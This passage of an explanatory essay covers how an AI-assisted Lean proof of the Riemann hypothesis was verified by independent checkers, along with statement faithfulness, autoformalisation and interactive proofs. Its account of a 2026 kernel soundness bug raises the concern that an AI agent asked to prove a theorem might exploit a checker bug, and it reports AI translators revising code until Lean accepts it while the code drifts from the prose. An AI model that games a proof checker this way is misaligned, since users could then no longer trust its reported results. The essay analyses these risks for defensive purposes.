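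His 62-gigabyte export of the proof contains every definition, statement and finished proof expression as plain data, in about 1.47 million entries. Checking an export guards against malicious code, because the checker reads the file without running anything in it. Compiling Lean code, by contrast, runs the programs that come with it, and a hostile program could slip a theorem into Lean's records without sending it through the kernel, or tamper with the computer so that it reported success regardless. The Lean Language Reference puts all AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberate attacks. Even if hostile code had altered the export while Lean was producing it, the checkers would still have had to accept or reject the altered expressions.

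Malformed data could in theory still cause a memory error in a checker, so Lean's strictest mode includes a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted.

By 22:05 UTC that evening, several checkers had finished:

| Checker | Written in | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 by about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Rust | Export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
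| con-leche | Lean | Export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Compiled files | Accepted all by about 21:55, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| Official kernel | C++ | Export | Still running, on a single thread |

Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron declined to check the export because they did not support one of its inductive types. They did not reject the proof, which would have meant finding a bad step. In their statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed con-ron and the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export.

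The remaining question, question 3, was whether the code proved the right statement. Members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that contained the statement without a proof and imported only Mathlib. Two programs then compared this file with the theorem in Alpöge's code, including every definition on which the statement depends, and found an exact match. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement in print the year before, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's proof. Because of the comparison, people only have to examine the statement, which is about two lines long, and the definitions behind it. They can leave the rest of the 17 million lines to the checkers.

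Claude produced the proof with Alpöge, wrote con-leche under supervision, and ran Sutherland's checks. This may seem worrying, but Chris Bailey developed nanoda, Carneiro developed lean4lean, and dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same export. Sutherland also posted his files with instructions, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can repeat the check.

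### The kernel bug of July 2026

All this assumes that the checkers are sound, meaning that they never accept a false claim. Carneiro notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Developers introduced some soundness bugs in Lean 4 when they added features to the kernel, mostly to make it faster. Carneiro argues that ordinary testing is a poor defence because these bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of.

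On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published Lean code, written with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the Collatz conjecture false. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Kumar's code had no gaps, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it.

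*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug that the "disproof" exploited. Before the kernel checks certain complicated inductive types, it converts them into simpler ones. Any part of the original definition that the simpler version did not use dropped out unchecked, so somebody could put an expression there whose types did not fit and derive a contradiction from it. Nanoda did check that part, but an older version had an unrelated bug that let this expression through. Nanoda had received a fix a week earlier, and Kumar's code passed only the out-of-date version. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

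A mathematician would have been very unlikely to hit this bug by accident, because Lean normally checks a definition before it reaches the kernel, and Kumar's code had to bypass that check. But AI systems had become good at finding exploits like this one. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that his code matched the old nanoda bug, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the bug report. Some mathematicians began to wonder whether an AI agent asked to prove a theorem might look for a kernel bug instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

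Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, drew harsher conclusions. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared Lean's practice of storing complete proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and similar systems, developers derive recursive functions and data types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. Lean does much of this inside the kernel. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends systems with smaller logics, such as HOL Light, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been formally proved correct. He grants that Isabelle has had soundness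 bugs too.

Paulson seems right about the size of the kernel, and Lean's developers are now simplifying it. But a second checker looks more useful than he allows. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught them all. These mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that anyone was relying on, so they don't quite contradict Paulson, but they do show that a second checker makes an attack harder. The Riemann check also depended on stored proofs, since Sutherland would have had nothing to export without them.

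A second checker is more useful when its author wrote it independently of the first. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over that part of the design. Checkers are now more varied. Breitner counts 36 programs in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, including some written in Rust, Lean and assembly language.

### Checkers with a soundness proof

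More checkers reduce the risk of a shared bug but can't rule one out. Breitner wanted a checker that came with a proof of its own soundness. On 30 July he asked Claude for a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It checked a good part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. Con-leche, which came out of the later work, avoids this bookkeeping because a single proof, completed in advance, covers everything the program will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. On Mathlib, con-leche needs about 0.69 times as many processor instructions as the official kernel.

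The soundness proof interprets Lean's expressions as sets. Roughly, every type becomes a set, and every expression of that type becomes a member of the set. In the small example above, h becomes a function from the set for A to the set for B, and h a becomes a member of the set for B. A contradiction, as a type, becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, that proof would become a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche can't accept one, as long as the background set theory is consistent.

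That condition is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. A soundness proof for Lean therefore has to assume something from outside Lean. Carneiro's earlier consistency proof, for the logic of an older version of Lean, assumed ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Con-leche's proof follows Carneiro's way of interpreting Lean in set theory. Most mathematicians already rely on ZFC, and many are comfortable with inaccessible cardinals, so the assumption adds little to what they believe. The proof also answers the worry that the rules of Lean's logic might be contradictory even when a program follows them perfectly, which no number of conventional checkers could settle.

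This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. The circularity would do harm only if the official kernel missed a mistake in that proof, the mistake concealed a real bug in con-leche, and a false theorem exploited the bug while also passing the other checkers. Nobody has shown that this can't happen, but much more would have to go wrong than did in the Collatz "disproof".

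The soundness proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and then used a tool for verifying Rust code to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. According to de Moura, the Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to share the same bug, so running con-leche and con-ron on the same export gives strong protection against compiler errors. He also expected Carneiro to complete a soundness proof for lean4lean within a few months. While working on that proof, Carneiro had already found one bug in the official kernel.

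### What people still have to trust

The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain after its strictest check. The verified checkers replace one of them, the soundness of Lean's logic, with an assumption about set theory. Someone who accepts the Riemann proof because of the checks described here is trusting that:

- Set theory is consistent, including the large infinities that the interpretation of Lean's logic needs.
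- Con-leche's soundness proof is correct and proves what its authors intended. The official kernel vouches only for the correctness.
- No error makes all the checkers accept the same bad proof. This includes errors in compilers and in computer hardware.
- The programs that exported the separately written statement and compared it with Alpöge's theorem worked properly.
- The sandbox was secure, if the same computer compiled the code and ran the checks. People who download the export to a clean computer don't need this assumption.
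- The people who ran the checks followed the instructions, which require a trustworthy copy of Mathlib and allow no axioms beyond the standard three.
- Those people reported their results truthfully. Anyone who repeats the check can drop this assumption.
- The formal statement, with all the definitions behind it, means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. No checker can test this.

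## How do people know what a machine-checked theorem says?

Suppose a file contains a statement named FermatsLastTheorem, followed by a proof. The kernel can check that the proof is a valid proof of that statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches its name, because it has no access to the books and papers that explain what Fermat's Last Theorem is. Somebody therefore has to read the statement, because it is easy to write one that is slightly wrong.

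### Two misleading statements

On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line example in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The correct statement requires a, b and c to be positive. Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would at least discover this mistake, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement.

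A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture. In his version of the conjecture, every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. He replaced the condition p + q = n with p + q − n = 0.

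On paper the two conditions are the same. In Lean, though, subtracting one natural number from another gives a natural number, so 6 − 20 is 0 rather than −14. The new condition therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every n in the conjecture. Karazoupis's proof used 3 and 3 every time. It had no gaps or extra axioms, and it passed all six kernel checks. He then compared the proof's answer with ordinary arithmetic for 999,998 even numbers and found it right for only one of them, 6.

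The theorem is true, so the kernels were right to accept it, and a seventh would have accepted it too. Karazoupis set out to mislead, so his experiment doesn't measure how often people write misleading statements by accident. Most Lean users would be suspicious of a subtraction in a one-line statement about natural numbers, but they might not notice it in a definition several files away.

Subtraction is one case of a general convention. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so where ordinary mathematics leaves a result undefined, the people who write the definition pick a default. In Lean, for example, 1/0 is 0. This saves users from repeatedly proving that a denominator isn't zero, but it also lets Lean accept some formulas that a mathematician would call meaningless.

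### Missing theorems and long definitions

By Buzzard's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, or 13%, have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. But someone who sees a paper with Lean code attached could easily assume that Lean had checked its main result.

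In other cases a formal statement exists but takes a long time to read, because its meaning depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, is an extreme case. A formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's public collection of formal conjectures takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, without any proof. *MathAdv* (2026), which introduces a set of advanced test problems, mentions candidate problems about curved spaces that nobody can yet state in Lean because Mathlib lacks the definitions.

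The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, made up of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom Math has announced a formal proof of it. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI, but only about 5,600 of these lines affect what the theorem means. They contain the definitions, including those of most of the sporadic groups. A specialist could read 5,600 lines, but in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

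AI systems now write many formal statements by autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Early results were poor. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites FormalMATH, an earlier project in which a check of meaning rejected 60.7% of the statements that Lean had accepted as well formed. Models have improved since, but an attempt by Meta in the spring of 2026 still went badly, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Meta's paper, the translation covered 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked for a correct statement and found a fatal error in every one he examined. Another member, Brian Nugent, found that, in the algebraic geometry book, the system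 had proved the results that were already in Mathlib and failed on the rest. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mostly by asking other AI systems.

### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann proof is much easier to assess, because its main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about the formal statement, takes out each clause in turn to see what it had kept out. The statement covers every complex number s and has three conditions and a conclusion:

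| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2 |

Without the second condition, the zero at s = −2 would make the statement false. Mathematicians call the zeros at negative even numbers trivial, and Riemann's hypothesis does not cover them.

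The third condition excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean's version must have one. Loeffler and Stoll's construction of the function subtracts 1/(1 − s), which Lean takes to be 0 at s = 1, and this gives the function a value of about −0.977 there. When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, he had not excluded s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a zero off the line, making the statement false. Since the value isn't 0, Lean can prove that the statements with and without the condition are equivalent, but including it means readers don't have to do that calculation.

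Readers also need to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, but they don't have to follow its construction. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. A standard theorem of complex analysis implies that only one function on the rest of the plane has both properties.

The wider result, about Dirichlet L-functions, needs more care because Alpöge's release has its own three statements for it. A Dirichlet L-function is the zeta sum with its terms multiplied by a repeating pattern of numbers, called a Dirichlet character. One statement rules out zeros with a real part above 1/2, but it doesn't cover the point s = 1 for characters whose L-function has no value there. In the other two, the claim is that any zero with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. One of these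 two covers all characters, and the other covers only the "primitive" ones, roughly those that don't come from a shorter pattern by setting some of its terms to zero.

As Artificial Wasteland points out, both of these statements would be false if they allowed a real part of exactly 0. For example, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, … keeps only the odd terms of the sum. Its L-function is (1 − 2⁻ˢ) × ζ(s), and the first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. This happens at every integer multiple of about 9.06i, including 0, so the function has infinitely many zeros with real part 0. That pattern isn't primitive, but the L-function of the primitive pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, repeated every five terms, still has a zero at s = 0. Mathematicians also exclude these zeros when they state the generalised hypothesis, so the strict inequality is correct.

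The shortened proof contains the same statement file as the original, byte for byte, but uses a later version of Mathlib, so the same words could have a different meaning. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions matched but some lower-level ones didn't, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. Artificial Wasteland wrote 32 small theorems about what the clauses do, and Lean accepts all of them with either version. This makes a harmful difference unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

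### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Bastounis and colleagues are mostly concerned with the prose proof that accompanies a formal theorem, rather than with whether the theorem is the one people have in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, and OpenAI's answer was yes. The company published a long paper and Lean code that it said formalised the paper's results.

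Bastounis and colleagues found differences between the paper and the code. One lemma in the paper concerns an unknown function whose rate of change in a certain direction is a given function F. To limit the size of the unknown function and its first m derivatives, the lemma requires control over the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest result in the code requires m + 5, so it is weaker. They differ because the paper and the code add up different infinite series. In a second case, a bound on the effect of pressure, the code's formula contains a quantity that the paper's doesn't, and the argument for it also differs. OpenAI's own model GPT-6 Astra reported both mismatches when Bastounis and colleagues asked it to look for discrepancies.

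They attribute the mismatches to how people use AI to translate proofs into Lean. Someone gives a system a formal statement and a prose proof, and the system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that procedure tests whether the code still follows the prose. In one example, they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), to write a valid Lean proof. A user who learned only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was right.

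*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* makes limited claims about this case, despite its alarming abstract. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The weaker lemma doesn't undermine the formal theorem, any more than the narrower intermediate results did in the Fermat code. But the mismatch removes a reason to trust OpenAI's paper, and anyone who wants to reuse the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to check the argument by hand.

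The nearest thing to a reply came ten days later in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven people who work on formalisation (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that there seemed to be little doubt about the Navier–Stokes solution, even though the prose proof was "mostly incomprehensible". They also agreed that many of the papers in OpenAI's October release diverge from their Lean code "in subtle or significant ways". Both groups trust the formal theorem, but neither would accept the prose just because Lean had checked the formal proof. That seems right to me, and it applies to any AI-written paper with Lean code attached.

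Mathematicians also argued about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem, a dispute unrelated to Lean. Charles Fefferman's official problem statement, written for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, includes an option that allows an external force on the fluid, and OpenAI's solution uses that option. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about fluids without such a force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. The one-sentence abstract of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* doesn't mention the force, although an expert could infer it, because the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without one. A formal statement can match the official wording exactly and still leave open the question most experts cared about.

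### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a general argument, which they summarise by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem". They imagine a textbook whose author has a long list of equations, each containing a number n and some other unknowns. The author picks one equation and defines n₀ as the smallest n for which that equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

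The remark is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, the remark refers to an n₀ that doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator would then have to refuse to translate it. A translator that always responds correctly must therefore be able to tell whether n₀ exists for any equation on the list. They prove that no program can do this, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem by deciding whether any given program ever stops.

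Their phrase "any computational problem" has a technical meaning. They rank problems by how many nested limits a computer needs to solve them. The halting problem needs one. A computer can answer "it never stops", run the given program, and change the answer if the program stops. The answer is right in the end, but until it changes, nobody can be sure that it won't. The textbook problem needs two limits, and more elaborate versions of it need three, four and so on. A perfect translator would have to handle them all, so its task is harder than any problem that a fixed number of limits can solve.

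Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't help, because Lean can accept a wrong one. For example, the equation x + y = n has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so n₀ doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore give n₀ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the remark about r as a theorem.

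This argument is mathematically sound, but it requires a translator to respond correctly to every possible text, a standard no human mathematician could meet either. Much of the difficulty also comes from counting the existence of n₀ as part of the translation. A translator could write "if there is such a number n₀, then …" and leave the existence question for someone to settle later. Bastounis and colleagues might object that this changes the author's text, but readers would be able to see the change.

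The impossibility of a method that works for all possible sentences hardly matters for one short statement that experts can read. For example, the Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that has a value everywhere except at s = 1, and experts can see that the formal statement excludes s = 1. The argument is more relevant to plans for translating whole libraries by machine, where people would not read each statement and one wrong definition could change the meaning of thousands of later theorems.

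Timothy Chow (2025) raised a subtler doubt on the Lean community's forum. Mathematicians generally agree that every theorem can have a formal version, but he thinks it is much less clear that formal versions capture everything mathematicians mean. For instance, mathematicians can define a group in Lean, in set theory or in several other systems, and it is hard to say which definition the ordinary word "group" refers to. This is a puzzle about meaning, and it would make people doubt a particular theorem only if the different versions disagreed about whether it was true.

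### Ways to check a statement

The simplest safeguard is to have someone other than the prover write a reference statement, as members of the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis. This works only if the reference is right, and Karazoupis's Goldbach theorem passed because the reference was misleading. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) opened a discussion of what people should require of such proofs, after noticing that hobbyists, mathematicians working outside their own fields and AI tools were all starting to use Lean.

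In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of Axiom Math explain that their system AxiomProver puts the statement in one file and the attempted proof in another, so a reader knows which file to examine to see what the theorem says. But if the system receives a problem in ordinary language, it writes both files, and a mistranslation of the problem would affect both.

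AI can also help with the reading. The MathAdv team found language models relatively good at judging whether a formal statement has the intended meaning, and had them check this before human experts did a final review. Meta's textbooks suggest keeping that final review.

People can also test a definition by proving small facts that ought to follow from it. Someone who doubted Karazoupis's version of Goldbach could use Lean to check whether 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for 20. Someone testing a definition of the smallest sporadic group could prove that the group defined has 7,920 elements. Most such tests catch only some errors, but a few settle whether the definition is correct, as the two properties of the zeta function do.

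Shared definitions get many such tests through ordinary use. If a definition in Mathlib is wrong, people who use it will probably soon find that they can't prove something they know to be true. This is one reason to prefer a common library to millions of lines of code that nobody uses again. Avigad and colleagues want a large library of high quality, and warn that a hurried effort to formalise everything could do lasting damage. In one case they describe, the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written code for a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The people already working on that project found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with help from AI, than to clean it up.

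A successful proof is also evidence that the statement is correct. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on the list. If a mistake in a definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. A mistake that added something to the list, however, would make the theorem weaker than the real one but still true, and the proof would still work.

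So a proof is good evidence that a statement isn't too strong, but poor evidence that it isn't too weak. Requiring a proof would have exposed the mistake in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not the one in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach. Readers of the Riemann hypothesis statement can therefore concentrate on whether its three conditions exclude too much. They exclude only the trivial zeros and s = 1. The length of the proof is also some reassurance. A statement that is too weak by accident often has a short proof, as the Goldbach one did, but the Riemann proof needed 76,000 lines even after Sernau's group worked hard to shorten it.

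## Can a weak checker catch a stronger prover's errors?

The programs that checked the Riemann proof went through every step, which was possible because the whole proof existed as a file. Often people want to check a machine's claim with far less work, or the machine has no formal proof to give them. Computer scientists study this problem as a contest between a prover, who argues for a claim and may be lying, and a verifier, who has less computing power and must decide whether to believe it.

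### Certificates

The verifier's job is easiest when the answer comes with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. For example, finding that 83 is a factor of 8,051 takes some work, but a single division confirms it and shows that 8,051 is not prime.

Some questions, such as Heule, Kullmann and Marek's colouring problem, have a certificate for only one of their two answers. A colouring that works is its own certificate, because anyone can check it against each triple. But no colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825, and the proof of that takes up 200 terabytes.

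NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. According to MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026), computer scientists don't expect every long computation to have a short certificate. To check a long computation without one, the verifier has to do more than read.

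### Interactive proof

In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff let the verifier ask random questions. László Babai independently had a similar idea. His *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* presents it as a fable in which the prover is Merlin, a magician of infinite intelligence whom nobody trusts, and the verifier is an impatient King Arthur.

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly. If they don't, he has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't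 see the difference.

In the formal definition, an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover, however powerful, convinces her of a false one with probability above 1/3. The limit on false claims is called soundness. The verifier can make both error probabilities as small as she likes by repeating the conversation and taking the majority result.

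### The sum-check protocol

*Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the technique behind most of what follows. The prover claims to know the sum of a formula's values over an enormous number of cases, and the verifier checks the sum without adding up all the values. A version with four cases can be worked by hand.

Let g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that g sums to 6 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so this is true.)

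1. The prover adds up the cases for y but leaves x free, and sends the result, 4x + 1.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 5, and confirms that they add up to 6. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say x = 10, where the prover's expression gives 41.
3. The prover fixes x at 10 and sends g(10, y), which is 21y + 10.
4. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 10 and 31, and confirms that they add up to 41. She picks another random number, say y = 3, where this expression gives 73.
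5. She calculates g(10, 3) = 10 + 3 + 60 = 73 herself and accepts the claim.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 7. If he sent the true expression, 4x + 1, the verifier would see that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1 + 5 = 6, not 7. He has to send a false one, such as 5x + 1, which gives 1 + 6 = 7. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values of x, and these two agree only at x = 0. If the verifier picks x = 10, the false line gives 51, so the prover has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) and g(10, 1) add up to 51, when they add up to 41.

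The prover needs another false line, say 31y + 10, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 10 + 41 = 51. It agrees with the true line, 21y + 10, only at y = 0. At y = 3 it gives 103, or 2 modulo 101, but the verifier calculates 73 herself, so she rejects the claim. She misses the error only if one of her two random picks lands on the single value where that round's false line agrees with the true one. The probability of that is at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%.

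This depends on the prover not knowing her picks in advance. If he knew that she would choose x = 10, he could send a line that gives the false total 7 but passes through the true value 41 at x = 10. She must also reject anything more complicated than a straight line, because a curve could meet the true line in several places.

If the formula has m variables, none raised to a power above d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a false total passes the check with probability at most m × d/p. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10^30 terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g. If the prime is 128 bits long and d is 1, the probability that a false total passes is below one in 10^36. The prover's work, however, grows with the number of terms, according to estimates in Georgetown University's *Lecture 3*.

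Logic can be translated into arithmetic by using 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A list of conditions becomes a formula that equals 1 in every case that satisfies them all and 0 in every other case, so adding its values over all cases gives the number of solutions. If there are no solutions, the sum is 0. Sum-check can therefore confirm that there are no solutions even when no short certificate of this is known.

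For the colouring problem, the sum would have 2^7,825 terms, one for each colouring, and the verifier could check it in 7,825 rounds. But the prover in the standard protocol would have to add up all the terms, which no computer could do, so the 200-terabyte proof is still the practical one.

### IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem

Progress was fast once the technique existed. A timeline in *Lecture Notes 22* dates the result by Lund and his co-authors to 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE thirteen days later. IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Two years earlier, negative results had suggested that interactive proofs might not be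 much more powerful than ordinary ones.

Shamir's theorem puts no limit on the honest prover's work, which can be far more than the computation takes. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to build a protocol that limits this work for computations without too many successive stages. The prover does only polynomially more work than the computation, and the verifier does little more than read the input. All these protocols assume exact arithmetic, but most scientific software rounds its numbers. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues extended sum-check to claims that are only approximately true, with a tolerance that the verifier can set.

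The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the 1990s, removes the need for the verifier to exchange messages with the prover. Anyone who has a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading a few random places, and the number of places doesn't grow with the length of the proof. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, any purported proof of it will probably fail, and repeating the check a few times makes failure almost certain.

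Random spot checks can easily miss an error in an ordinary proof. If one line in a proof of 17 million lines were wrong, someone who read 1,000 random lines would have about a one in 17,000 chance of finding it. The rewriting works for the same reason that sum-check catches a cheating prover, which is that two different simple polynomials disagree almost everywhere. Once the proof is encoded as values of polynomials, a single error affects a large share of the text.

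This would have saved little time on the Riemann proof, because con-leche needed only minutes for it, and whoever rewrites a proof has to process all of it anyway. Later methods based on the theorem are more useful to someone who rents another company's computers and wants to know that the company ran the right program. Cryptographers can compress the evidence into a short message that can be checked without further messages between prover and checker, though its soundness usually depends on assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

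### Limits on short proofs

To write a probabilistically checkable proof, a prover has to start from an existing proof, and some theorems, such as Gödel's self-referring statements, have only impossibly long ones. In 1936 Gödel announced, without proving it, the more general result that theorems with long proofs in one formal system can have much shorter proofs in a stronger one (Cavagnetto, *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*).

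*On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first published proof of Gödel's claim, which compares first-order arithmetic, which deals with numbers, with second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers. For some collection of theorems provable in both, a fixed number of steps is enough to prove each theorem in second-order arithmetic, but no fixed number is enough for all of them in first-order arithmetic. The same is true at each higher level. A prover can therefore sometimes shorten an impractically long proof by adopting stronger axioms, but the verifier then has to trust those axioms.

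These methods also need a formal claim. Sum-check requires a polynomial, and the PCP theorem applies to proofs in a fixed logical system. A company asking whether a software design is sensible, or a doctor asking whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data, has no formal claim to check.

### Debate between two AIs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win.

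"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because a debater who knew of a better one, or of a better objection, would have mentioned it. This depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question whose answer might vary between settings.

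They also drew an analogy with PSPACE, in which a polynomial-time program stands in for the human judge. If one AI, Alice, presents evidence and the program checks it, they can settle questions in NP. If a second AI, Bob, may reply, Alice wins when she has a statement that no reply by Bob can defeat. Each further turn adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply …", and with polynomially many turns, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs also cover PSPACE, using one prover and random questions. Debate replaces the randomness with an opponent who has a reason to look for errors in the prover's argument.

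Suppose, for example, Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, one more than the true number. The judge asks her how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

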